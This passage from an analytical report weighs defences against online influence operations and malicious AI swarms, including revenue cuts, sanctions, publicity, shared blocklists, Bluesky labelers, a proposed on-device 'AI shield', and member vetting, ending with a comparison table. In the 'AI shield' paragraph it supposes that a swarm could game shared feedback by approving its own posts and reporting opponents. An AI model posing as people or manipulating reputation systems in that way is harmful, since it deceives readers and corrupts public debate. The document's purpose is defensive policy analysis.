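Cutting off income works against publishers who post political content for money. The Global Disinformation Index (2026), which campaigns against advertising on disinformation sites, argues that governments should treat this as part of their defence against foreign interference. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to pay nothing for posts by malicious AI swarms and to ignore fake engagement when they share revenue. These measures could ruin operators like the young people in Veles, but they would not reduce a state-funded operation's budget.

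Sanctions and criminal charges are meant to reach the sponsors themselves. A sanctioned company may have to use intermediaries to rent servers or buy advertisements abroad, which costs money and gives more people the chance to expose it. But sanctions and charges don't always stop an operator. The Social Design Agency was under American, European and British sanctions when researchers linked it to the hijacked Bluesky accounts. More than seven years after American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, Google was still removing YouTube channels linked to it, one in October 2025 and eight in December. Nobody can count the operations that sanctions and charges have prevented.

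Publicity can destroy an identity that took time to build. Once OpenAI had exposed the seven invented Iranian journalists, an editor could check whether a contributor was one of them. Publicity also meant that the people Russian operators had recruited for a research centre in Latin America could learn who they had been working for. But it does much less damage to accounts that nobody trusted, and some operators may welcome it because it makes people suspicious of one another.

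Schroeder and colleagues propose a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence and publish verified reports of influence operations. Regulators could then base penalties on those reports instead of relying on platforms' own announcements. The researchers concede that governing parties may not want strong rules, since domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of manipulation.

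### Tools that need no centre

On an open network, nobody can order every server to remove a propaganda account, but servers and readers can share the work of finding such accounts. The most direct way is a shared blocklist, such as IFTAS's list of unmanaged Mastodon servers. Blocking a server raises the propaganda operator's costs because every account on it loses its audience on each server that uses the list.

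The main weakness of server blocking has been low take-up, with only about 5% of servers blocking the unmanaged ones. Blocking those would have harmed few real people, since according to IFTAS propaganda accounts completely dominated them. But blocking a busy server with a handful of fake accounts would cut off all its other users. Administrators can instead ask IFTAS for access to its database of known accounts and remove them individually, but this takes more work.

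A blocklist also gives power to whoever maintains it, because one mistake can isolate a server from everyone who uses the list. The risk is greater for small servers, since fewer people will notice or complain. Publishing a reason for each entry and allowing appeals reduces the risk. Bot operators can respond to a blocklist by moving to other neglected servers, and the campaign IFTAS tracked had already spread across 180 servers.

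Labelling services leave the decision to the reader. People who subscribe to a Bluesky labeler can choose whether to hide accounts it marks as suspected bots or just see a warning on them. If the labeler is biased, they can unsubscribe. The bot's operator loses some readers but keeps the account and its followers, including those who trust its politics more than they trust the labeler.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest a similar tool, an "AI shield", that would estimate how likely a post is to come from an AI swarm. It could run on the reader's own device to protect their privacy. People could also share anonymous feedback to warn others, but the researchers point out that a swarm could do the same, approving its own posts and reporting its opponents.

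Administrators can also vet new members, but this takes a lot of time. In the spring of 2026, the average server used by the Russian campaign got about one fake account every fifteen days. At that rate, an administrator who gets 50 sign-ups a day and spends two minutes on each would spend 25 hours reading applications for each fake one. On a server with two sign-ups a day, it would take one hour. Vetting is therefore easier for small servers, although a convincing application may still get through.

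Servers can vet each other too, by limiting what a new server may send, as Bluesky does, or by accepting posts only from servers they have approved. The second method would stop an operator from setting up a new server without permission, but it would also stop an honest person from doing so. If most large servers adopted it, the network would no longer be open in practice.

Laws written for large companies could have a similar effect. Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to have the power to make platforms watch for coordination around the clock, but acknowledge that badly designed requirements could hold back decentralised networks. A volunteer who runs a server for 300 people couldn't meet such a requirement, and might have to close the server or move its members to a large company.

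### The defences compared

| Defence | Cost it raises | Effect on spam | Effect on influence operations | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing coordinated groups | Time spent building accounts and followers; labour of avoiding detection | Strong if accounts repeat themselves | Strong against prepared fake accounts, weaker against real supporters and varied AI accounts | Genuine campaigners may lose accounts |
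| Limiting strangers' reach | Winning real followers | Strong, especially for replies | Strong against accounts without followers, weak against popular or hijacked ones | Newcomers struggle to be heard |
| Personhood credentials | Finding a real person for each account | Very strong | Strong against invented crowds, weak against paid supporters | Excludes some people; privacy risks |
| Bonds | Deposits, and the loss of those that recipients claim | Strong in private messages | Weak, because sympathisers don't claim | Small for most, heavy for people with unpopular views |
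| SIM rules and action against sellers | Price and supply of accounts | Strong for a time | Modest; some states have their own equipment | ID checks; fewer anonymous phones |
| Cutting advertising income and payouts | Lost income | Strong where the platform or advertisers pay | Strong against publishers working for profit, none against state budgets | Some honest publishers may lose income |
| Sanctions and publicity | Intermediaries, hiring, reputation | Little | Uncertain; several operators carried on | Real critics may face false accusations |
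| Shared blocklists | Audience on other servers | Strong if large servers take part | Useful against neglected servers; operators can move | Real users of blocked servers lose contacts |
| Labels | Credibility and some readers | Moderate to strong | Limited by who subscribes and whom they trust | Low, apart from wrong labels |
| Vetting members and servers | Time needed to get each account or server accepted | Strong | Moderate; patient operators get through | Delays for newcomers; volunteers' time; less openness |
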